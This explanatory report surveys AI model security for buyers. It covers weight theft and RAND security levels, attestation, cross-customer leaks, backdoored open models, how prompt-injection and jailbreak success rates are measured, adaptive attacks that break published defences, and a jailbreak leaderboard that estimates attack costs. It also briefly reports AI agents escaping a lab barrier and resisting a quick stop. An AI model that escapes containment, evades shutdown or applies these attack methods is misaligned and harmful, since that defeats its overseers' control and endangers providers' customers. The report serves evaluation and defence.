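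Limiting the rate at which data can leave a machine makes model weights slow to steal, because a frontier model's weights run to terabytes. One terabyte takes about 17 minutes to transfer at a gigabyte per second, nearly 12 days at a megabyte per second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. A machine that only answers questions can still work over a slow connection, because text needs little capacity. RAND places limits enforced by hardware at SL4, since an intruder who controls the machine could switch off a limit in its software.

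The experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some called them extremely useful and said legitimate users would hardly notice them, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to ordinary work. Part of the difficulty is the amount of text a service sends out. A service that writes 100 billion words a day sends out roughly 600 gigabytes, so an intruder who could hide data throughout those answers could in principle remove a terabyte in a few days or weeks, depending on how much each answer can conceal.

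One response is to check that the model would have produced the answers leaving the servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such a scheme, which aims to lengthen the time covert theft takes from minutes and hours to days and years, as a step from SL3 to SL4.

To reach SL5, the highest security level in RAND's 2024 framework, providers would have to keep stored weights on a network with no connection to the outside world and limit what even approved staff can carry out of the room. RAND concluded at the time that nobody could yet achieve this level.

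RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published two years later, is more optimistic. It describes SL5 buildings for running trained models, divided into zones separated by data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction. The centres would also have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. The researchers think companies can build such centres today with proven technology, but still recommend detailed design and prototypes first. They recommend the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the design doesn't remove the problem for a public service that changes its software every week.

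Others are trying to write requirements for this level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of a standard for AI data centres, cites US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence and for shielding equipment so that its electromagnetic emissions don't reveal data.

RAND's lists also require attempts to break the controls. At SL3, the company should give an elite outside team substantial funding and access to designs and code. At SL4, people and automated tools should try to steal the weights. A buyer would learn more from the results of these exercises than from a list of installed controls, because the exercises test how the controls work together.

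### What developers promise, and who has checked

Most large developers have published policies that promise stronger security for more dangerous models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found commitments on weight security in all but one, from the South Korean company Naver.

Not all developers use RAND's scale. Google DeepMind does, and its framework sets SL2 as the target for the first danger thresholds in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. But the company promises only security "generally aligned" with that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this wording vague, though it praises the company for explaining its reasons. Google DeepMind also says it is adopting RAND's goals and principles, but not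 the concrete measures listed under each level, so an outsider can't use RAND's list to check which measures the company has promised.

Google DeepMind's SL2 target for models that could greatly assist cyber attacks also seems inconsistent with its reasoning. The company notes that well-resourced states might want such a model, yet SL2 covers neither states nor insiders. For harmful manipulation, it argues that the harm would develop more slowly and that society has other defences, so costly security might hold back innovation by more than its benefits justify.

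OpenAI and Anthropic each grade models on their own scale. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR compared, distinguishes High from Critical capability and requires "appropriate security controls" while a High model is being developed. A Critical model requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired each capability threshold with required safeguards when METR compared it, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. A buyer comparing the three companies has to translate between their scales, and there is no agreed way to do so.

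These commitments do not show that the controls work. METR's comparison and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* both assess published policies and do not test whether a company's systems can be broken into. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the security of frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, some of them exceed the targets in their own policies, but the figure is a commentator's estimate, not an audit result.

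Reported breaches give some reason for doubt. According to the article, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but if the reports are accurate, the contractor's access fell short of RAND's SL3 list, which requires suppliers to be as secure as the company they serve.

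RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside the laboratory, crossing a barrier that was supposed to contain them. This was not a theft of weights by an outsider, but anyone removing weights from a leading laboratory would have to cross similar barriers. RAND's categories of attacker consist of people and organisations. An AI agent already running on a company's network is in a position closer to an employee's. A company that lets agents do its engineering should therefore restrict them much as it would restrict a member of staff who might steal.

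Slow connections limit how much data can leave before a provider responds. In September 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop its research agent. That incident did not involve weights either, but in the same time nine terabytes could leave at a gigabyte per second, compared with only 90 megabytes at ten kilobytes per second.

### Copying a model through its answers

Controls on stored weights do not stop someone who learns about a model by asking it questions. In the 2024 extraction of part of OpenAI's production models, the weakness lay in the last step of the computation. A model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. It computes the scores as

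z = W h

where h is a list of d internal numbers, W is the last layer, and z is the list of scores. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 4,000. Each z then contains 100,000 numbers, but all of them derive from only 4,000, so they lie in a small part of the space that 100,000 numbers could fill. With enough score lists, an observer can work out the size of d and recover W, up to a change of coordinates.

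In this example, W contains 400 million numbers, only 0.1% of a model with 400 billion, and the method doesn't reach the layers below. It also needs detailed information about scores. When providers restricted that information, some customers lost a useful way to judge how confident a model is.

Distillation is harder to prevent because it uses the answers that the provider sells. RAND's list for SL3 includes a limit on requests per account, but this achieves little alone because an attacker can spread requests across many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could exceed in a day. The provider therefore also has to detect which accounts are connected.

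RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that nobody knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were or how well the defences worked. The attacks have since become much better documented, but evidence about the defences comes mainly from the providers. Anthropic's figure for harvested data and OpenAI's for hidden reasoning measure different things, and neither measures how good a model a competitor could still train on the data that gets past the defences.

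### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them in memory to run the model. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this with processors that isolate a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though the technology was not yet ready for production.

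Isolation is useful to a distant owner only with proof that it is in force. Attestation supplies this as a cryptographic statement by the hardware of which software it is running. A company called OPAQUE built a standard around the idea, as Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports. Its Weight Custody Manifest is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, where a contract alone can't stop copying. The weights travel in encrypted form, and a server called a key broker decides whether to release the key:

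1. The program that will run the model asks the broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The processor, and the graphics chip where the owner requires it, signs a statement. It ties the challenge to a fingerprint of the running software and to a temporary key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, confirms that nobody has revoked them, and makes sure that the statement is fresh.
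4. If everything meets the conditions that the model's owner has approved, the broker encrypts the weight key so that only this program can open it. Otherwise it releases nothing.

The single-use challenge prevents someone from replaying a statement from an earlier, legitimate launch. The owner can also withdraw access later if conditions change.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Pogorelec notes that the public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 checks skips the cryptographic verification of graphics chips. Passing all 91 confirms that the code follows its own rules, but users still have to test the machines they plan to use.

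In any scheme of this kind, the broker can't tell a genuine signature from one made by an attacker who has physically extracted a signing key from a chip. Researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges the problem but doesn't claim to have solved it. Attestation also only identifies the software, so the broker will release the key to an approved program even if it has a flaw that lets users read the weights.

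Confidential computing can protect customers too. A hospital could check a provider's attestation before sending patient records, which would give it some assurance that the provider's administrators can't read them in memory. Cryptographers have also developed ways for several parties to compute an answer together without revealing their inputs to one another. These methods don't require trusting a chip, but they take a lot of computation.

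### Leaks between customers

A provider's store of processed prompts holds the intermediate numbers the model computed for each token. If all customers share the store, response times can reveal one customer's text to another.

The most direct fix is to give each customer a separate store. An insurer whose requests all begin with the same instructions, for example, keeps nearly all the benefit and loses only the rare match with another company's prompt. But if policyholders' personal details follow those instructions, a store for the whole company could let one policyholder test guesses about another, so only the instructions should be shared. Providers lose more speed by separating stores when many customers start from the same public template.

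Zhou and colleagues point out that servers also process different customers' requests together in batches, so one customer's requests can change how long another waits. Some services use semantic caching, which reuses stored results for questions with similar meanings, and this can also affect response times. A provider can hide the difference by delaying fast answers, but it then loses the speed that caching was meant to provide.

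Encrypted network traffic can still leak information about a model's answers. Many services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. An observer on the same network can't read the pieces but can see their lengths, and Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed responses from those lengths. The provider can pad the pieces to a uniform size, which uses more data, or send several together, which makes the answer appear less smoothly.

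### Which model is answering?

Customers also want to know that the model they pay for is the one that replies. If the weights are public, a tester can run a reference copy, send the same prompts to it and the service, collect many answers from each, and measure how much the two sets differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and measures again, repeating this many times. If the real difference is larger than almost all the random ones, the service is probably running something else.

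This kind of evidence showed that 11 of 31 addresses for Meta's Llama models gave measurably different output. Even with a 5% risk of a false alarm at each address, chance alone would produce only one or two such results. The test works poorly for closed models such as Claude, because only the provider has a reference copy. A customer can compare a reseller with the original service, or the service today with the same service last month. But a provider that recognised the test could send those prompts to the right model and the rest to a cheaper one.

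Such tests can also miss deliberate tampering. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The firm used a public dataset and a rented chip. When a secret trigger appeared inside a programming tool, the model handed over the project's access credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about one chance in a thousand of including it.

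Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that download public models to check each model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour. They write in their joint paper, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A signature shows that a file matches the one its developer published, but it gives no protection if the developer planted a backdoor.

Customers of a hosted service never receive the model file, so they have no signature to check. Attestation could let them verify the model if the provider's hardware reported a fingerprint of the weights along with the software, but the provider has to install and offer it. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that customers could not by themselves adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. Only 13.3% of the 120 studies in the survey addressed customers'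 interests, namely whether a service delivers the promised model, its availability and cost, or accountability.

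## Why can buyers not compare the security figures that providers publish?

Customers who cannot inspect a provider's hardware or weights depend on what the provider publishes. Much of this appears in the system card, where a provider reports its tests of a model at release. A card may give an attack success rate, the share of prompt-injection attempts that work, but each provider decides what to attack, who attacks it and how to count successes.

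### Four disclosures from spring 2026

The technology news site VentureBeat compared what four large developers had published about prompt injection by the end of May 2026.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, LlamaFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Tool use, coding, computer use, browsing | Connectors | No published test | Filters around a model |
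| Attacks | Adaptive | Already known | None | From the public benchmark AgentDojo |
| Result | Browser: 31.5% of attempts succeed without safeguards, 0.5% with them | Robustness score of 0.963 | No figure | 17.6% succeed without filters, 1.75% with them |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) covers four surfaces, or settings in which the model works. In the browser test, professional red-teamers attacked the model in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training, with ten tries in each. The table gives figures for the model with "thinking" switched on, so that it reasons before it acts. Anthropic also ran a one-week bounty in which outsiders tried to break the model live.

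OpenAI's figure dates from April and covers only connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email or file storage. A higher robustness score is better, and the earlier GPT-5.4-thinking had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, failures rose from 2 to 37 per 1,000 attacks.

Google listed prompt injection among the risks it mitigates in Gemini 3 and claimed stronger resistance to it, but gave no number. Its safety report describes red teaming for other dangers. Meta published no model card for a closed model. Its figures are for LlamaFirewall, which combines a guard classifier called PromptGuard 2 with an auditing tool called AlignmentCheck. Meta tested these filters on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The results measure how well the filters protect a test model, so they don't describe any service a customer might buy.

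In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the failure rate in its browser test had fallen to 3.70% with thinking and without safeguards. GPT-5.5's score, converted to a failure rate, is also 3.7%. However, OpenAI used known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic used adaptive attacks in a browser, so neither figure predicts how the model would do on the other company's test.

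VentureBeat counts the 31.5% in Anthropic's favour because the company tested hard and published the result. The disclosure deserves that praise, but a buyer can't tell from the figure whether Opus 4.8 was more or less secure than GPT-5.5. Providers also have an incentive to test less, because hiring better attackers produces a worse number, and buyers who compare only headline percentages will tend to prefer the provider that tested least.

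### Surfaces, settings and safeguards

Figures from a single company also vary a great deal, depending on how the model is used and whether safeguards are on. In coding, single attempts to attack Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Attacks through the browser succeeded more often than those in coding when safeguards were off, but less often when they were on. An average of the coding and browser figures would mislead a customer who uses the model for only one of them.

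The figures also depend on the model's settings. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8's browser rate was 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without it. For Opus 5, the rate was slightly lower with thinking (3.70%) than without it (4.30%). A customer who turns on thinking to get better answers may therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on the model.

Buyers also cannot assume that a provider's most capable model is its most secure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos classes. Yet without safeguards, Sonnet 5 had a browser attack success rate of 0.93%, compared with 29.7% for Mythos 5. The earlier Mythos Preview had a rate of 5.9%, so a newer model in the same line can also do worse.

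The largest difference is between finished products and direct access to the model. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% figure for Opus 4.8 applies to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, two Anthropic products with the full set of safeguards. Developers who bought access through the programming interface got the model without those safeguards. An insurer that built a browsing assistant this way should have started from the 31.5% figure, about 63 times as high, and then tested the effect of its own filters and permissions.

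The same applies to the best figure so far. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but those tests ran in Anthropic's own software. For a customer of the bare interface, the relevant figures are still 3.70% and 4.30%. Nor does the result show that the finished product is free of risk. If attackers could break 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still record no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

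"With safeguards" also means different things at different times. When Anthropic tested its older Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, the attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A buyer told only that safeguards were on could not tell whether they stopped a twentieth of the otherwise successful attacks or more than four fifths.

Anthropic also changed its test. It tested Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, and Opus 4.8 with professionals who had ten. So the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% doesn't show that the newer model was four times as easy to hijack. Anthropic makes a better comparison within a single test, in which Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% and Opus 4.8 had 31.5%.

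### Attempts, scenarios and persistent attackers

Testers can report the share of all attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. When every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the per-scenario rate is always at least as high as the per-attempt rate.

Anthropic's browser test made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, or 1,290 in total. A per-attempt success rate of 0.5% means that six or seven of them worked. With that same 0.5%, the per-scenario rate, which is the share of environments where at least one attempt worked, could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all the successes were in one environment, to 5.4%, if each was in a different one.

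An attacker can also try more often than a tester did. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.5% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The result is about 5% for ten attempts and over 99% for 1,000. An assistant that reads thousands of documents from attackers therefore faces a serious risk, even if the rate for one document seems negligible.

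The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and real attempts often aren't. Suppose two services both publish an attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt. In the first, every scenario is equally vulnerable, so 100 attempts on each scenario breach about 39% of them. In the second, one scenario in 200 is breached on every attempt and the rest never are, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker, and 100 attempts on each still breach only 0.5%.

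Measured results tend to lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the rate was 33.6%, fairly close to the 38% the formula predicts. With 100 attempts it was 63%, far below the predicted 99%, evidently because some scenarios were much harder than others.

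The gap was even larger for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports attack success rates without safeguards of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%, so a buyer who saw only first-attempt figures would have badly underestimated the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

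The formula can also understate the risk, because attempts are not always independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first, and one who finds a working attack can reuse it against other customers until the provider notices. But account suspensions and repairs to filters reduce the number of useful attempts. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and a published curve of success against the number of attempts is more useful. Anthropic gives such figures for some surfaces, at 1, 10 and 100 attempts or at 1 and 200, while OpenAI's 0.963 is a single score.

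### Known attacks and adaptive attackers

The choice between a fixed list of known attacks and adaptive ones can change a result more than any of these differences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A program did much of this work by proposing attacks, scoring how close each came to succeeding, and using the scores to propose better ones. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. All 12 defences were broken, most of them with attack success rates above 90%.

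The defences failed in different ways:

- Some add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, and an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- Others train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on AgentDojo, and the researchers reached 96% in the same setting.
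- Guard classifiers did little better. Google's Model Armor, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from the firm Protect AI all let through more than 90%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, let through 71%.
- MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call probably came from a hidden instruction. Attackers who knew nothing of this design succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew it succeeded 95% of the time.

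Meta reported 1.75% for its PromptGuard classifier and auditing tool together, while Nasr and colleagues attacked PromptGuard without the auditing tool, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a buyer should not expect the 1.75% to hold against an attacker who adapts.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already found much the same on a smaller scale. They used 100 test cases to test eight defences on agents built on two small public models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. For each defence, they searched for a string of text that would make the agent call the attacker's tool. These attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. One detector had flagged 61% of the original injections, but it flagged only 1% of the adapted ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the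 Llama agent.

These results have limits. Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the internals of the model and the defence, which an outsider attacking a hosted service wouldn't have. Ordinary attacks succeeded against the undefended Llama agent only 9% of the time, so part of the rise to over 50% must come from a stronger attack rather than a fault in the defence. Nasr and colleagues let their search program see the detectors' confidence scores and assumed that the attacker had a lot of computing power. They tested whether the defences could be broken, and did not try to measure the resources this would take. They also mostly tested one defence at a time, without the account reviews that a provider would add. They still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

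Even so, the studies show that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is very weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so people at all three companies knew this argument by October 2025. Six months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 still reported only resistance to known attacks.

A claim of adaptive testing isn't enough either, because a defence's designers may not attack it very hard. Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, had faced adaptive attacks in its designers' own tests, but Nasr and colleagues later broke it in 100% of cases.

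Most published defences have had even less testing. Of the 50 that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, researchers had tried only 15 on a production service, whereas 45 of 70 studies of attacks and measurements had used one. For most of the other 35 defences, nobody has tested whether results from a public model on the designers' own machines hold for the services that customers buy. Among the 20 defences meant to keep a model's behaviour within its rules, five had a full adaptive test, seven a partial one and eight none. Whether a test counts as fully adaptive is partly a judgement, and the survey's two coders agreed less often on this than on anything else.

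### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Someone also has to decide which attempts count as successes. This is fairly easy for prompt injection in agents, because a tester can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file as the attacker intended. Zhan and colleagues counted a direct attack as successful if the agent called the harmful tool. They counted data theft as successful only if the agent both fetched the data and sent it to the attacker.

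The attack success rate also depends on how garbled output is counted. Small models sometimes produce garbled output that neither carries out the attack nor resists it. Zhan and colleagues counted these cases as failed attacks, but the benchmark they used also has a success rate that excludes them. If 20 of 100 attempts succeed and 20 produce garbled output, the rate is 20% with the garbled cases included and 25% without them.

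Jailbreaks are harder to judge, since the tester has to decide whether an answer is harmful and how detailed it must be to count. Testers usually leave this to another language model. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results then depend on the instructions given to the judging model, and on the model itself, which changes over time. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker can also learn to get a high score from the judging model without getting a harmful answer, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

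Small errors by the judge matter most when the true attack success rate is low. Suppose that 0.5% of attacks work and the judge wrongly marks 1% of the failures as successes. The tester will report about 1.5%, three times the true rate. If the judge instead missed half the real successes, the tester would report 0.25%. Differences this large between two providers' figures could come entirely from their judges.

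Success rates are also hard to compare when some of the attackers are human. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 69%, and the contest participants succeeded in all of them. But a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the 100% measures what the whole group could do. A single skilled attacker might have done worse than the program.

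### Security promises in safety frameworks

Buyers could try comparing what providers promise instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores the published policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

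The widest differences are in containment, meaning the security measures that keep a model from being stolen or escaping. Amazon scores 74%, because it describes its measures over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scores 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver zero. Meta scores 75% on a separate criterion about the level of protection it aims for, because it sets out a goal, but it says little about how it will reach that goal.

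Scores are lowest for assurance processes, a term the researchers use more narrowly than most people do, for measures that give positive evidence of safety when a model might act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%, and the median is 6%.

No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Even if every provider measured success in the same way, buyers would have no promised figure to compare the result with. Outside checks are also rare. Only Anthropic and OpenAI describe a substantial process for outsiders to verify containment, and each scores 25% for it. OpenAI requires independent security audits for models of High capability but gives no detail for the more dangerous Critical level. All twelve companies score zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

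The scores cover only published policies, so a company with strong security will do badly if its policy is short, and one that breaks its promises will still do well if they are detailed. Amazon's 74% therefore doesn't prove that its models are harder to steal than OpenAI's. The researchers also helped the company G42 write its framework, which came third overall, though they disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

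Ratings of the companies, like the companies' own figures, are hard to compare. SaferAI's researchers give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another project that grades developers, also gives Google DeepMind 20% but gives Meta only 5%. One reason for the difference is that SaferAI's researchers score only the frameworks, while other assessments also count research and system cards.

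### Why providers withhold detail

The Opus 5 card includes instructions that Anthropic gave to a model it had asked to review a draft of the section on alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as intended. In those instructions, Anthropic said it did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing Opus 5, or publish claims it could not yet support, but otherwise wanted to be as open as possible.

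These reasons apply to some details more than others. The text of a successful attack could help the next attacker, and so might a description of a filter's weak points. The number of attempts per scenario and whether the safeguards were switched on seem much harder to misuse. Anthropic has published such details for several surfaces, which suggests that the risk is tolerable. Commercial caution is a more plausible reason for leaving them out, since a provider that reports 31.5% next to a rival's 0.963 may lose customers who don't read the methods.

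A provider may reasonably leave a figure out of a system card to avoid making an unsupported claim, but buyers can't tell whether that is the reason. The provider may instead have run no test or disliked the result. VentureBeat advises customers to treat a surface with no published rate as untested, and to run their own attacks before they deploy an agent.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. SaferAI's researchers note that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and California can now fine large developers that break their own frameworks. A company that promises little has less to fear from such a law. The researchers accept that some flexibility may be sensible while the technology is uncertain, but phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave customers with nothing to check.

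## How much does protection differ between vendors?

Providers' own figures come from different tests, so a fair comparison needs an outsider to run the same attacks on every model. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 for four companies' flagship models. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each model and counted how many were universal, meaning they worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields.

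| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The researchers had run the same attacks two weeks earlier on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in either.

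### How FAR.AI built and graded the attacks

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Each attack starts with one of 23 ways to present the harmful request, such as a fictional document. It may add a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

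The 360 harmful requests include 72 on each of five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical questions that have little legitimate use, whatever the asker's motive. Specialists from two outside firms reviewed these questions. The other half are broader and make the harmful purpose obvious.

Running every attack on every request would have taken about 2.2 million responses from the four models, so FAR.AI used a three-stage filter. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The first stage needed only 240,000 responses. It loses few good attacks, because one that works 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing that stage.

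OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers on how far they complied, whether they addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content they contained. An answer had to pass on all three to count as a success.

The red-teamer's choices made a large difference. About 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal against Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. But both sets did best in the same fields, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

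### What does a jailbreak cost to find?

The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and variations on the same trick are not independent discoveries, so FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker with the same tools would expect to spend before finding a first reliable jailbreak.

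This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in all. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of how many trials it takes to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. In simplified form, the expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × r

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that survive the first screen, and n is the number of candidates the attacker goes through before finding a universal one. The factor r is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and rises if they resemble one another, because a cluster of similar attacks is harder to hit by chance than the same number spread out.

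Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of candidates survive, and one candidate in 50 is universal. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and 50 candidates cost $87.50. If r is 2, the cost doubles to $175.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber, and one for Gemini costs from $307 in chemistry to $581 in cyber. Attackers who skip the cheap screen pay several times more. When FAR.AI varied its assumptions, the dollar amounts changed considerably, but the order of the models stayed the same. The amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

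FAR.AI's publicity is less precise than its technical work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its launch post, puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, which appears to be the simple average. It also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every field, but that amount buys an attack that is universal in at least one field. Attacks from the random search tended to work in only one, and none worked on Grok in biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the press release, adds together the results of the two searches and reports 448 "distinct" jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, although many must share most of their parts.

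The "hundredfold" gap between models holds for Grok but not for Gemini. Dividing $14,200 by each model's average cost gives a gap of at least 245 times for Grok and at least 51 times for Gemini. Using the attacker's expected cost in each field instead, the gap ranges from at least 24 times for Gemini in cyber to at least 139 times for Grok in chemistry.

### Zero successes in 1,000 attacks

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but some may exist among the combinations it didn't try. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This is about 37% for p = 0.1%, 5% for p = 0.3% and just under 2% for p = 0.4%, so a search of this size would often miss jailbreaks as rare as 0.1%. FAR.AI's 95% confidence interval for p (the Wilson interval) runs from zero to 0.38%. The upper end would mean 380,000 working jailbreaks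 among 100 million combinations. The 500 expert-built attacks also failed, which is further evidence of strength, but the formula doesn't apply to them because they weren't random.

The $14,200 figure comes from a similar bound of three successes in 1,000. FAR.AI gives the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also found nothing. The figure therefore reflects the extent of the search, and the four models' true costs in biology could be very different.

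When FAR.AI's staff graded 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated judge had also missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it misses the same share of every attack's successes, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to be scored at 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect attack would score only about 67% on average. The share must vary between attacks, though, because ten expert-built attacks passed the 75% mark in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of security than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed only 11.4% of the successes.

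FAR.AI argues that these errors do not affect the comparison, since the judge missed similar shares for Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini (24.7%). But the staff found no real successes among the 200 answers they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the judge's miss rate for those two families is unknown. Even so, the judge's errors alone could not account for a gap between hundreds of successes and none.

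### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It excluded adaptive ones, because they are too expensive to repeat across thousands of combinations. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was explicit that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

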